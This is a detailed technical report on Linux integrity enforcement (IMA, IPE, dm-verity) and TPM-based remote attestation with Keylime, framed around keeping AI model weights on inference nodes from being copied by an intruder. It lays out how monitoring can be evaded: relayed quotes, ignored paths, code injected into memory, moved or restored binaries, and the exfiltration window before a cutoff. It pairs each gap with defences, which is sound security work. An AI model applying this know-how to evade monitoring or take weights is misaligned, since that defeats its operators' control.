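| `/dev/shm` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| A dm-verity image that the intruder built | Runs if the image includes a matching hash | Refused | Refused, as the root hash has no valid signature |

An IPE policy lists the sources that may supply code. Tmpfs is not one of them, so the policy needs no specific rule for `/dev/shm`. With IMA, a program might run unchecked from any file system that the policy skips.

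IMA and IPE also treat old versions of programs differently. IMA accepts an old version with a valid signature, in almost any location, until its hash or signing key is on `.blacklist`. IPE refuses the old version if an intruder copies it off its volume, but accepts it if the intruder mounts the whole old image, unless a rule denies that image's root hash.

### The case for a separate mechanism

IPE's developers wanted a locked-down system that would check certain data files as well as programs. They first compared dm-verity with IMA plus EVM, and chose dm-verity for three reasons.

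Their first reason was that dm-verity stops attacks that IMA and EVM miss. IMA can't check every file a program reads, because log files and other changing data would fail, so the developers had used SELinux labels to select the important files. An attacker with access to the disk could delete all the extended attributes, including the label. The IMA rule would then no longer match, and since EVM runs only when another component such as IMA calls it, neither would check the file. dm-verity's hash tree also covers the attributes, so reading the altered data would fail. The developers also considered a malicious disk that supplies the approved program when IMA hashes it and different code when the kernel reads it again to run it. dm-verity stops this attack because it checks both reads.

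The second reason was speed. IMA has to read a whole file before its first use, whereas dm-verity checks only the blocks that the node reads. According to openSUSE's guide, programs with IMA signatures took about 30% longer to start in an artificial test if IMA had not already checked them, but the effect should be smaller in practice. The third reason was that dm-verity needs one signature for a whole volume, while IMA and EVM need two for each file.

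The developers still needed a policy to go with dm-verity. It had to be signed, resist rollback, offer a permissive mode, support revocation and be auditable at any time. They also wanted to be able to replace the whole policy in one step without a reboot. IMA did not meet all these requirements, and the developers preferred creating a separate mechanism to making risky changes to IMA.

Some of these objections are weaker now. Since 2022, IMA has been able to require signatures on fs-verity hashes, and fs-verity checks each block as the kernel reads it, so a malicious disk can't swap the contents later. The 2023 change made revocation the default. In August 2026, Bravi added a measurement of the loaded IMA policy for nodes that don't require a signed one, according to the Linux kernel's history. But IMA policies still have no version number, and an administrator can only add rules to a custom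 policy on a running node. IPE's version check lasts only until the next reboot, which limits its advantage over IMA in resisting rollback.

IMA also does things that IPE can't. It can require a signature on a settings file, whereas IPE controls only code, firmware and a few files that the kernel loads. It works on an ordinary disk with a package manager, and its measurements give a remote verifier TPM-protected evidence.

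| Property | IMA appraisal | IPE |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One file | A disk image, or one file with fs-verity |
| Software update | Install packages whose files have signatures | Build and sign a new image, then switch to it |
| Policy update on a running node | Add rules, if the kernel allows it | Replace the whole signed policy |
| Writable files | Accepts changing files by updating their hashes | Refuses to run code from them and ignores data |
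| Evidence for a verifier | File hashes and signatures in the measurement log | Local audit records only |
| Switching enforcement off | Requires a reboot | Root can do it on a running node |

IPE and IMA work well together on an inference node built from a single image. IPE refuses code from outside the signed volumes, and IMA measures what runs and records the volumes' root hashes. IMA can also appraise the few settings files that must stay outside the image, if the company signs them. IPE has operations that control the loading of IMA policies and certificates from files. With the example policy's default, IPE would refuse to load an IMA policy file, even from the signed volume, until the company added a rule for `op=POLICY`.

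Also using IMA appraisal for all programs would add a second check that does not depend on IPE's permissive switch, but the company would have to sign every file in the image as well as the image itself.

### From logging to enforcement

If a company switches on enforcement before every legitimate file has a valid signature, the node may not start. Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* describes how to prepare a server for IMA appraisal. Adding a trial period, the process looks like this:

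1. The administrator installs a plug-in for the package manager that saves the signatures in Red Hat's packages to `security.ima`, then reinstalls every package. They also rebuild the initrd so that it loads Red Hat's public key at boot.
2. The company signs the files in its own packages, using a key certified by an authority that the node's kernel trusts. It has to sign separately any program that did not come from a package, such as an inference server in a container image.
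3. The node runs its normal work for a while with measurement rules and the `ima-sig` template. Any program in the log without a valid signature is one that enforcement would block. `log` mode gives similar information, but only with Secure Boot off, and then the kernel doesn't load Machine Owner Keys, so files signed under such a key would fail.
4. If the policy also covers changing files, the administrator turns off Secure Boot, starts the node in `fix` mode and opens each file once so that the kernel stores its hash. They then remove the option and turn Secure Boot back on.
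5. The administrator signs the policy, loads it by hand and checks that the kernel has accepted it. Only then do they copy it to `/etc/ima/ima-policy`, from which systemd loads it at every boot.

Step 4 approves whatever is on the disk, including anything an intruder has left there, so it should be run on a freshly installed machine. Red Hat warns administrators not to skip the check in step 5, because systemd stops the boot if it cannot load the policy.

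Routine maintenance can also cause failures later. According to openSUSE's guide, an ordinary `cp` command does not copy extended attributes, and many editors save a file by creating a new one without them. Software updates fail if the new packages have no signatures, so it is sensible to try each update on a few nodes in enforce mode before installing it on the rest.

If a node no longer starts, Red Hat suggests temporarily turning off Secure Boot, starting a shell in place of systemd, or telling the kernel not to initialise IMA. The last two need only a change to the kernel command line, so an intruder who can edit it can use them too. Before relying on enforcement, the company should embed the command line in a signed unified kernel image and keep a separate recovery image that cannot obtain the key to the weights.

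The move to IPE is simpler because the company approves a whole image. It can start a node with `ipe.enforce=0` and collect violations while the node does its normal work. Each audit record includes the program, usually the file's path, and the policy line that would have blocked it. Most violations will probably come from programs installed outside the image, which the company can add to the next build or remove. Violations without a path come from programs that generate machine code in memory. No IPE property can approve such code, so under a default of `DENY` the company has to turn off code generation or replace the program before enforcing the policy.

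## Remote attestation: proving a node's state to another machine

IMA appraisal and IPE run inside the node, so an intruder who replaces the kernel can bypass both without anyone outside noticing. Remote attestation lets a second machine check a record signed by the node's TPM. The company can then allow access to the model weights only if the check passes.

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force framework. The last column applies the framework's roles to a cluster of inference nodes.

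| Role | What it does | On the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The inference node |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with a policy | A server that the company runs elsewhere |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The service that holds the key to the weights |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The TPM's manufacturer |
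| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The firmware vendor and the company's own build system |

One of the framework's use cases is protecting a machine learning model. A device must pass attestation before a service gives it the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device.

### Enrolling the node's TPM

The verifier must be sure that a real TPM signed the evidence. Otherwise an intruder could write a program that imitates a TPM and signs the PCR values of a clean node. Each TPM therefore has an endorsement key (EK), a key pair whose private half never leaves the TPM. The manufacturer usually stores a certificate for the public half in the TPM.

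To sign quotes, the node has its TPM create another key pair, the attestation key (AK), rather than use the EK. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide to attesting routers and other network devices, says this key should be of a restricted type that can sign quotes but not other objects. Root can then ask the TPM for a quote but can't make it sign an invented one.

Someone still has to confirm that the AK and the EK belong to the same TPM. Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, the paper that introduced the attestation system Keylime, do this with a challenge:

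1. The node sends its identifier and both public keys to a server called the registrar.
2. The registrar checks with the manufacturer that the EK is genuine. It then encrypts a random key K so that only the private EK can decrypt it, and sends the node `Enc_EK(K)`.
3. The node's TPM decrypts K only if it also holds the AK.
4. The node returns `HMAC_K(ID)`, a hash of its identifier computed with K, and the registrar marks the AK as valid.

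An imitation TPM fails this challenge. It has no manufacturer's certificate of its own, and if it presents a certificate copied from a real TPM, it can't decrypt K.

### One check, step by step

Once the node has enrolled, the verifier can check it as often as the company likes. Each check follows the same steps:

1. The verifier sends the node a new random number, called a nonce, and a list of the PCRs it wants.
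2. The TPM signs a quote, `Sign_AK(nonce, PCR values, TPM clock)`. The node returns it with the boot log and the IMA log.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the enrolled AK. This exposes a quote that software has invented or changed.
4. It compares the nonce with the one it sent. If the intruder has replayed a quote from before the break-in, the nonce will be wrong. The verifier also rejects an answer that arrives too late.
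5. It replays both logs and compares the results with the quoted PCRs. If the intruder has deleted the copying tool's entry, the values will differ.
6. It compares the log entries with its policy, starting with the boot log. The IMA log deserves trust only if an approved kernel wrote it.
7. It sends the result to the relying party.

Fedorkow and colleagues allow a verifier to skip a log if the PCR value is on the approved list. This works for the boot registers because firmware starts the same programs in the same order each time. It rarely works for PCR 10, whose value depends on the order in which a running node happens to open thousands of files.

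The TPM signs the quote, so it doesn't need encryption to protect it from changes. Companies may still want to keep the logs confidential, because an attacker could use them to learn which software versions a node runs.

### Quotes relayed from a clean machine

Suppose an intruder controls node A, while node B is clean. When the verifier sends A a nonce, A forwards it to B, obtains a genuine quote with B's logs, and returns them as its own. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the logs match.

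To detect server A returning server B's quote, the verifier must know which attestation key (AK) belongs to which server. Fedorkow and colleagues have the manufacturer issue two certificates with the same serial number, one for the AK and one for the key that identifies the device when it opens an encrypted connection. If A opens the connection but returns B's quote, the serial numbers in the two certificates differ.

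By default, Keylime doesn't check which server a TPM is in. The node reports its own identifier, and the EK certificate identifies the TPM but not the server that contains it. According to Keylime's security documentation, the TPM specification requires a link between the two but offers no built-in way to establish it. Operators can use the manufacturer's device certificates or keep an inventory of which EK is in which server. In the bare-metal cloud that Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues described in 2019, the provider published each server's EK so that customers could confirm they had received the server they reserved.

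The intruder can also relay in the other direction, with A posing as B to obtain B's decryption key. Schear and colleagues prevent this by having the node create a temporary key pair, NK, and including its public half in the quote:

`quote = Sign_AK( H(nonce || NK), PCR values )`

The verifier encrypts its reply with the public half of NK, a key pair whose private half is on machine B. Machine A can forward B's quote but can't decrypt the reply without that private half. If A substitutes its own key, that key's hash won't match the one in B's quote.

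With both links in place, A can't relay through a clean node over the network. The protection is weaker if the intruder also has root on B, because root can ask B's TPM to sign a quote that names A's key. If the intruder does this using programs already on the approved list, B's logs will look normal. Certificates don't help against someone who moves the chip, either. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a counterfeit device with a stolen TPM may be indistinguishable from the real one, so the owner also has to protect the hardware physically.

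On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. According to Keylime's documentation, no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs, and most hypervisors no longer link them to a hardware TPM. Google Cloud lets a customer look up the EK of a given machine's virtual TPM. Without such a check, a customer could accept quotes from an attacker's virtual TPM.

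### Keylime's components and policies

Keylime is an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client applications, lists its four components:

- The agent runs on the node, collects quotes and logs, and sends them to the verifier.
- The registrar stores each node's EK and AK and checks that they belong to the same TPM.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and sends out a revocation notice if a node fails.
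- The tenant is a command-line tool with which administrators add and remove nodes.

Administrators write a runtime policy for the IMA log that lists file paths with their accepted hashes, the keys that may appear on the kernel's keyrings, and patterns for paths to ignore. The policy can also accept files by signature. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes a test in which root runs a script that is not in the policy. The verifier finds 781 acceptable entries and one unknown file, marks the node as failed and stops polling it.

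Patterns for ignored paths are risky because the intruder can save the copying tool in a path that matches one. The IMA policy that Keylime uses for demonstrations has a similar gap. It skips overlayfs, the file system on which many containers run, with the comment that users "almost always want to ignore" containers. If the company runs its inference server in such a container, neither the server nor a tool started in the same container will appear in the log.

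### What Keylime's users have to trust

Keylime's documentation assumes an attacker who controls the network and most of the node, including its files and memory. The attacker may also control the agent, which only passes on evidence that the TPM protects. But the attacker is assumed not to control the verifier, the registrar, the tenant or any "attesting environment", a term that covers the TPM, the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel. Keylime's guarantees therefore don't hold against an intruder who uses root access to alter the running kernel.

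The documentation also excludes attacks that exploit a poor policy, a configuration mistake or information missing from the logs. Keylime does not protect the policy. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) notes that attestation is no more trustworthy than the policy, and that operators typically protect it with a digital signature. Keylime recommends creating the policy on a computer with no network connection.

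These assumptions make the verifier and registrar attractive targets. An intruder who controls the verifier can approve any node, so the company should run it on separate machines with different administrators. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can also accept results only from a verifier that has itself passed attestation.

### When someone alters the registrar's records

In November 2025, Keylime's developers had to deal with a flaw in how the registrar handled repeated registrations. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-13609*, an attacker could register a different TPM under an existing node's identifier. The new record replaced the old one, which let the attacker impersonate the node. The EK challenge does not prevent this because the attacker's TPM can be genuine, and the challenge does not prove that the AK belongs to the TPM in that particular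 server.

The flaw affects versions before 7.14.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-13609* (2025) rates it 8.2 out of 10 and indicates that the attacker needs high privileges. An inventory of EKs kept outside Keylime would expose the substitution if someone checks it before adding the node to the verifier.

A flaw published in February 2026 let anyone who could reach the registrar over the network list nodes, delete them and read their public TPM data, without needing any privileges. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026) explains that the registrar should have required a certificate for administrative operations, but versions 7.12.0 to 7.13.0 treated it as optional. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709* rates the flaw critical and recommends restricting the registrar's network port to the verifier and tenant machines.

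Altered records don't always lead to a false pass. In the thesis *Empirical Evaluation of Integrity Attestation Procedures in Public Cloud Environment*, Gupta changed the verifier's and registrar's databases in a test installation of Keylime and tried to insert a malicious intermediary. The changes redirected traffic, but Keylime's cryptographic checks prevented it from trusting the intermediary. Changing where messages go is therefore less dangerous than changing which TPM a node's identifier refers to, as the 2025 flaw allowed.

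Red Hat proposes limiting the damage from a registrar compromise by keeping every quote and log, and recording each link between an EK and an AK in a tamper-resistant public ledger. Investigators could then work out which past results had relied on a false link. They could also replay old evidence against a stricter policy, for example to find out when a node first ran a program with a newly discovered flaw. Each quote includes a nonce and a TPM clock value, so nobody could replace a record with a copy of an earlier one without being detected.

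### Making access depend on the result

Like any measurement, attestation prevents nothing by itself. The company has to withhold something that the node needs until the node passes.

**Releasing a key.** The company stores the weights encrypted, and a key service gives the key only to nodes that pass. A node that has started an altered kernel or initrd then never obtains readable weights. Schear and colleagues split the key so that the verifier can't release it alone:

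`K = U XOR V`

The customer generates K and a random V, and computes U from them. The customer sends U directly to the node, while the verifier sends V only after the node's measurements pass. Neither U nor V alone reveals anything about K. The node discards K and V after use, so after a reboot it has to pass another check to obtain V.

A service can give each approved node a certificate or token to present to other services. *RFC 9334* calls this the passport model. It's fast because those services don't have to contact the verifier, but an intruder who takes over the node can use the token until it expires. *TPM-Attest* (2026), an anti-cheat design for games on Linux, uses short-lived tokens that the client has to keep renewing. In the background-check model, the service receiving a request forwards the node's evidence to the verifier for each decision. This takes longer, but it suits rare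 and important requests, such as one for the key to the weights.

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues kept each new server in an isolated network, called an airlock, until its firmware passed attestation. Approved servers then joined the customer's network and received the keys for their disks and connections, while rejected servers stayed isolated. With the researchers' own firmware, a server was ready in under three minutes without attestation and under four minutes with it.

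**Revoking credentials.** If a running node fails attestation, the verifier can notify the services that issued its certificates and keys. Schear and colleagues use an ordinary certificate authority for this, so that existing network and storage software can respond without supporting TPMs. Revocation stops further access but can't remove a key or weights already in the node's memory. To remove those, the company needs to disconnect the node, reboot it and have trusted firmware clear the memory.

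Automatic revocation gives an attacker another target. Keylime counts a false attestation failure as a successful attack on the system, because it could cause further failures across a network. False alarms can also have innocent causes, such as unexpected software updates. A company should therefore decide in advance how many nodes the system may disconnect automatically before a person has to approve the next one.

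### Sealing a key to PCR values

A node can also protect its disk encryption key without a verifier. The TPM encrypts, or seals, the key together with a list of expected PCR values, and decrypts it only while the PCRs have those values. If an intruder restarts the node with a different kernel, the values change and the disk stays encrypted.

Sealing works without a network connection and needs no central server that could fail or be compromised. But the company can't easily withdraw the key from a node. If someone finds a flaw in an approved image, the TPM will keep releasing the key to that image until someone changes the policy on the node itself. With remote attestation, the verifier can reject the image on every node as soon as the company updates one policy. Updates are also harder with sealing, unless the key depends on a signed policy like the one described for PCR 11.

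A key sealed only to the boot PCRs remains available after boot, so an intruder who gains root later can use the TPM to unseal it. The company can prevent this by sealing the key to the value that PCR 11 has while the initrd is running. systemd later extends that register, and the TPM then won't release the key until the next boot. However, a disk key that the node has already obtained stays in kernel memory.

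Keys that never leave the TPM can have stronger protection. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a 2026 review by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, describes a system called AutoCert that seals a device's integrity key to its PCR values. If the device's state changes after a check, the device can no longer use the key to prove its integrity. Sealing a key this way could not protect the weights directly, because the node has to hold them outside the TPM to run the model.

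### How much an intruder can copy before the cutoff

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues tested revocation in 2019, using Keylime and servers connected by a 10 Gbit/s switch. On one server, they ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime detected the violation in under a second and signalled the other servers to revoke the key that this server used for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic. The whole process, including cutting the connections, took about three seconds. The TPM delays were simulated, as in their IMA test.

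At 10 Gbit/s, a server can send 1.25 GB a second, so an intruder could copy up to 3.75 GB in those three seconds. A real intruder may have longer, because the verifier checks each node only at intervals:

`data copied = network speed × (wait for the next check + time to detect and cut off)`

Operators set the interval, so no single figure applies to current deployments. In 2016, Schear and colleagues estimated that an inexpensive verifier could monitor hundreds of virtual machines with a detection delay of 5 to 10 seconds. The TPM limits how short the delay can be. In their tests with a physical TPM, detection took at least 781 milliseconds, most of it spent producing the quote.

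The table assumes that the tool starts immediately after a check and that detection and cutoff take three seconds, as in the 2019 experiment. The intervals and the faster network are illustrative.

| Time between checks | Longest window | Copied at 10 Gbit/s | Copied at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 s | 3.75 GB | 37.5 GB |
| 10 s | 13 s | 16 GB | 163 GB |
| 1 minute | 63 s | 79 GB | 788 GB |
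| 10 minutes | 603 s | 754 GB | 7,538 GB |

A model with 500 GB of weights would take 400 seconds to copy at 10 Gbit/s and 40 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. On the faster network, an intruder could therefore copy all the weights between checks made once a minute. Even an incomplete copy may be useful to an intruder who can take the rest from another node.

An intruder with root can also try to extend the window by stopping the agent or blocking its messages. The verifier then receives no evidence of the tool, so the company has to set a time limit for answers and treat silence beyond it as a failure. That limit adds to the window. The company should also investigate every unexplained reboot, because a reboot erases the record.

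The cutoff must also cover the route the weights take. In the 2019 experiment, the other servers stopped accepting the revoked server's traffic, but that would not stop a tool with a separate internet connection. A company can send all outbound traffic through a gateway that enforces revocations and limits the transfer speed. At 1 Gbit/s, copying 500 GB would take more than an hour, and an intruder could copy at most about 8 GB in a one-minute interval. Using IPE or IMA signatures to block the tool from running avoids the delay, as long as the intruder can't turn off enforcement.

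## What load-time checks miss on a running node

An inference node can run the right kernel on sound firmware, pass every attestation and still execute unapproved code. IMA, IPE and dm-verity check code when the kernel loads it from a file or a disk. This leaves gaps that an intruder can use without altering the kernel. Code can run without coming from a file, or it can come from a file that the policy skips. IMA may not log a file it has measured before, and an approved interpreter can run an unchecked script.

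### Code that never comes from a file

A process's memory consists of regions, each with its own read, write and execute permissions. Some regions map a file, such as a program or a library. Others are anonymous, meaning no file backs them. Programs constantly request anonymous memory as working space, and they can ask for it to be executable. IMA then has no file to hash, so it adds no log entry and PCR 10 doesn't change.

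An outsider who exploits a bug in the inference server can make it request executable memory, fill that memory with instructions from the network and run them. An intruder who already has an account on the node may not need a bug. The ptrace system call, which debuggers use, lets one process read and change the memory of another, including its instructions. An intruder with root, or on many systems just the inference server's own account, can use ptrace to overwrite part of the approved program while it runs, without changing the hash or signature of the file on disk.

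Legitimate programs also create code in memory. JavaScript engines and the Java runtime, for example, use just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. The machine code depends on the input and the processor, so nobody can list its hash in advance. A JIT compiler and injected code make the same request for executable memory, so the kernel can't distinguish them.

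IPE with a default of `DENY` refuses both, but it does not check what a debugger writes into memory that is already executable. A skilled attacker can also avoid adding new code by using return-oriented programming, which makes the hijacked process jump between short fragments of the instructions it already contains. Every instruction that runs then comes from an approved file, so no load-time check can detect the attack.

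Some researchers try to verify what a program does after it has started. Wegscheider and colleagues call the result dynamic evidence and describe several designs. In one, ISC-FLAT, the device logs the destination of each branch the program takes, and the verifier reconstructs the path through the code. A complex program has an enormous number of valid paths. To avoid listing them all, another group converts the traces into graphs and classifies them with a neural network, but the classifier can miss an attack or flag a valid run. An inference server with many threads and large libraries would be hard for either method.

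### Six attacks on a game

The anti-cheat design *TPM-Attest* shows the difference between files and memory. Its server lets a player join only after checking a TPM quote and the IMA log from the player's computer. The design assumes the cheater has root, which the intruder on the inference node may also have.

In the researchers' first test, the server rejected all 500 scripted sessions, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering: a replaced program, a shortened log, a log with duplicate entries, a replayed report and a software imitation of a TPM.

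Zero misses in 500 sessions is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose five attacks that they had designed the system to catch. A changed hash fails the same comparison every time, so the hundredth repetition of an attack adds little to the first. The result would put the true miss rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, only if the sessions were a random sample of real attacks. The test shows that the system works as intended, but not how often it would catch other attacks.

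They then ran six attacks against a demonstration game:

| Attack | Result | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the game's program after boot and restart it | Blocked | 15.0 s |
| Edit the IMA log | Blocked | 15.1 s |
| Send an old report again | Blocked | 0.1 s |
| Run the game in a virtual machine with a software TPM | Blocked | 15.3 s |
| Change the running game's memory with a debugger | Missed | None |
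| Put code into anonymous memory | Missed | None |

The researchers had predicted both misses and placed such attacks outside their threat model. Of all the results, the misses apply best to an inference node, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a gap exists, and this gap comes from how IMA works rather than from anything specific to games. The four blocked attacks are harder to generalise from, because the researchers used a single desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700, Ubuntu 22.04 and a firmware TPM, and did not try commercial cheating software.

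The first check took 15 seconds on average, with about 8,000 entries in the log. Reading the log and building a hash tree over it took 12.2 seconds, the TPM quote took 2.1 seconds, and the network and server took 0.7 seconds. Later checks took just under three seconds because the software reused the hashes it had already computed. Hashing 8,000 short entries should take a small fraction of a second, so the 12 seconds are probably due to unoptimised Python code in the prototype, but the time for the quote is harder to reduce.

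For a game, these delays only make the player wait, since the session can't start until the check ends. On an inference node that is already running, they give an intruder more time to copy weights before the cutoff.

### Files that the policy skips

Two policies can exempt a file from Keylime's checks, and an intruder needs a gap in only one of them. The IMA policy on the node determines which files the kernel records, mostly by file system type. The verifier's policy then determines which of the recorded entries to ignore, by path.

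The exceptions described earlier for `/dev/shm` and container file systems are easy to inherit by accident. An older edition of Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* includes an example policy that skips tmpfs, the in-memory file system behind `/dev/shm`. A company that copied such a policy and added its own rules below it may still have the exception, because IMA uses the first rule that matches.

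One kernel developer defended skipping tmpfs by arguing that it starts empty and the running system fills it, so its integrity is a run-time problem rather than a load-time one. That reasoning fits temporary data but is less convincing for programs, because the kernel loads programs from `/dev/shm` the same way it loads any others.

Linux also lets a process create and run a file in memory that has no name in any directory. The kernel builds these files on tmpfs, so a rule that skips tmpfs also skips them. Mount options on `/dev/shm` don't affect them. IPE blocks them under the example policy because they don't come from a signed volume.

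A company can look for such gaps by running a harmless unapproved program from every place where the node permits writing, and from inside a container, and checking whether the verifier reports each run. Reading the policies is not a reliable way to find the gaps because two rules can interact. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes either policy.

### Files that IMA has already measured

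*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang et al., 2025) examines how Keylime and IMA perform in practice. It identifies five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade detection, according to the summary in *PRA-TLS*. It also reports that ordinary software updates caused false alarms.

In February 2025, Nicholas Wang, from the same university, asked the kernel's integrity developers about problems from experiments with the same two systems. He doubted that changes to Keylime alone could solve them. Two arise because IMA measures an unchanged file only once.

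Load-time checks can miss a program that is moved after it first runs. Suppose Keylime's policy ignores everything under `/var/cache`, and an intruder runs a copying tool from there. IMA logs the tool with that path, and Keylime ignores the entry. The intruder then moves the tool to `/usr/local/bin`, which Keylime does check. If both directories are on the same file system, the move changes only the file's path, so IMA treats the file as already measured and adds no entry when it runs again. Wang pointed out that an attacker could continue like this until the next reboot.

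This evasion depends on the ignored path. If Keylime had checked the first entry, it would have found an unknown hash, and the later move would not have mattered. Making Keylime check every path where anyone can place a program therefore closes this gap without changing the kernel.

The other problem concerns old versions. Suppose the node runs a program with a security flaw, and the company then updates it:

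| Event | New log entry |
|---|---|
| The node runs the old version | Old hash and path |
| The node runs the new version after the update | New hash, same path |
| The intruder puts the old version back and runs it | None |

IMA's maintainer, Zohar, replied that an update normally creates a new file, which IMA measures when a process first uses it. Wang (2025) agreed that this explains the second entry but not the missing third one. In his group's tests, the restored program never produced another entry if it was at its original path, whether or not it was the same file on disk, because IMA's table of logged entries already contained one with the same hash and path.

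Because the log has no new entry for the restored version, a verifier that still accepts the old hash can't detect that the flawed version is running again. If the verifier instead rejects the old hash and replays the whole log, it will also reject every node that ran the old version before the update, even those that haven't run it since. Reading only new entries avoids these false alarms but misses the restored version.

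Rebooting after a security update resolves this, because the new log starts empty and the old version would have to appear there if anyone ran it. Rebooting takes time, since the operator has to move work off the node, restart it and load the weights again, but a node that runs from a single dm-verity image has to reboot for each new image anyway. The compile-time option that makes IMA log duplicates helps less. It should produce a third entry if the intruder writes a fresh copy of the old program, but not if they moved the original aside and later moved it back, because IMA would not measure that file again.

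The developers accepted both problems as real. One explained, about moved files, that IMA gives no guarantees about paths. It is meant to record what a process reads, wherever the file is, because that is what can corrupt the process. Earlier patches to protect directories had stalled. The developers had no good solution yet for old versions, though IMA could perhaps record the use of an outdated program as a separate event.

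In a reply that Wang quotes, Zohar mentions discussions about making measurements expire after a set period, for example by storing a time with each cached result. IMA would then measure the file again at its next use. Nobody had submitted patches for this, and Zohar said they would be welcome. Expiry alone would give the moved tool a new entry, because its path has changed. It would not help with the restored program unless IMA also logged duplicates.

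### Scripts

Wang's third problem was scripts. If the intruder runs a Python script directly as a program, IMA measures both the script and the interpreter. If they pass the script's name to Python as an argument, IMA's rule for programs covers only Python, which is on the approved list. A rule for every file that root reads would record the script too, but only when root runs it, and it would fill the log with data files. Linux 6.14 added a better method, the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag, with which an interpreter can pass an open script to the kernel before running it. The kernel runs the checks it would make before executing a program, including those of IMA, and returns permission or an error without executing anything. IMA can therefore measure or refuse the script however the user invoked it, and IPE can apply its `EXECUTE` rules.

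The method works only if the interpreter requests the check, so developers have to change each interpreter, and one unchanged interpreter on the node is enough to get around it. It also doesn't cover code that someone types, pipes in or passes on the command line, because the kernel has no file to check. An interpreter could refuse such input, but only if its developers have added that feature. *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on integrity checks for Arm processors, mentions a system called USIM that measures text files IMA does not cover. The simplest remedy is to leave shells and interpreters out of the image. Many inference servers are Python programs and need an interpreter, but a company can still remove the ones the server doesn't need.

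### False alarms after updates

A verifier that compares every file with a list of hashes also raises false alarms when the software changes. An automatic update installs a new library, a process loads it, and IMA logs a hash that isn't on the list. The verifier can't distinguish the new library from one an intruder installed. In experiments by Ruffin and colleagues, unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation this way.

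After one of these alarms, Keylime by default stops polling the node. Until someone investigates and restarts the checks, an intruder can run other programs without causing a new alarm. If most alarms come from updates, administrators may also get used to clearing them without looking at the file that caused them.

Ruffin and colleagues reduced the problems by generating policies dynamically, although *PRA-TLS* notes that the process still relies on continuous online monitoring. New hash lists can prevent false alarms but do much less about missed attacks, because they can't make IMA log a moved file or detect code in anonymous memory.

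According to its manual, Keylime's policy tool can produce such lists from a file system, an RPM package repository, an existing list or an IMA log, and can merge the new hashes into an existing policy. A log from a running node contains only the files that the node uses, but it has the same drawback as a boot policy made from a model node. A repository is a cleaner source, but it may contain thousands of programs that the node never needs, including file-copying tools.

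The order of the steps decides whether an update causes an alarm. If nodes download packages directly from the distributor, new files can arrive before their hashes do. A company can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the repository:

1. It copies the new packages to the internal repository but does not release them yet.
2. It generates hashes from them and adds these to the verifier's policy.
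3. It lets the nodes install the packages and restarts each node.
4. It removes the old hashes once every node has restarted.

Approving files by signature avoids most of this work, because a new file with a trusted signature needs no new list. Packages then have to carry a signature for each file. This is harder on Debian-based systems because a package can run its own scripts during installation, before a hook that runs at the end could attach signatures to the files. Engineers who want IMA signatures there have patched the package manager itself.

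Updates are still a practical obstacle to deploying attestation. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) lists methods for handling system updates among what remote attestation needs to be feasible, along with easier policy generation and clearer results. An inference node that runs from one image is much easier to handle than a general server. The company builds each image itself, so it can generate the list of hashes in the same build and turn off every other source of updates.

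### Controls that narrow the gaps

Other Linux controls stop some of the code that load-time checks miss. They differ in which attacks they stop and in what they prevent the company's own engineers from doing.

The mount option `noexec` stops the kernel from running programs on a file system or mapping its files as executable code. Setting it on `/var`, `/tmp` and `/dev/shm` keeps a copying tool in any of them from running, even if the IMA policy skips that location. It causes no measurable slowdown, but it breaks software that unpacks or compiles libraries in a temporary directory. Root can remount the file system without the option, so on its own it mainly restricts ordinary accounts. A separate kernel setting, `vm.memfd_noexec`, can block executable files that exist only in memory.

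Yama, a small Linux security module, limits ptrace. At its strictest setting, no process can attach to another, even as root, and nobody can relax the setting before the next reboot. The same restriction covers the other system calls for reading and writing another process's memory, so it also keeps a tool from copying the weights out of the inference server. But engineers can't attach a debugger to a server that has stopped responding, so they have to reproduce the fault on a test machine, which may be difficult if it occurs only under real traffic.

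*TPM-Attest* recommends a different control, the kernel's lockdown mode, and states that it prevents root from attaching to running processes. A company should not rely on lockdown for that. Lockdown is designed to protect the kernel from root, for example by blocking unsigned modules and direct access to kernel memory. It is not designed to protect one process from another, so it is useful alongside Yama but does not replace it.

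SELinux can restrict each program separately. Its policy can deny the inference server `execmem`, the permission a process needs to create executable anonymous memory, while granting it to another program with a JIT compiler. SELinux can also forbid remounting and ptrace, which protects the other controls from most processes running as root.

The next table shows what each control does against a given attack, provided that the intruder has not switched the control off:

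| Attack | `noexec` on writable storage | Yama's strictest setting | SELinux without `execmem` | IPE with default `DENY` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in `/dev/shm` | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Tool in a nameless memory file | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Debugger that overwrites the server's code | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Exploit that puts code in anonymous memory | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
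| Exploit that reuses approved code | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Script passed to an interpreter | Only if the interpreter asks | No effect | No effect | Only if the interpreter asks |

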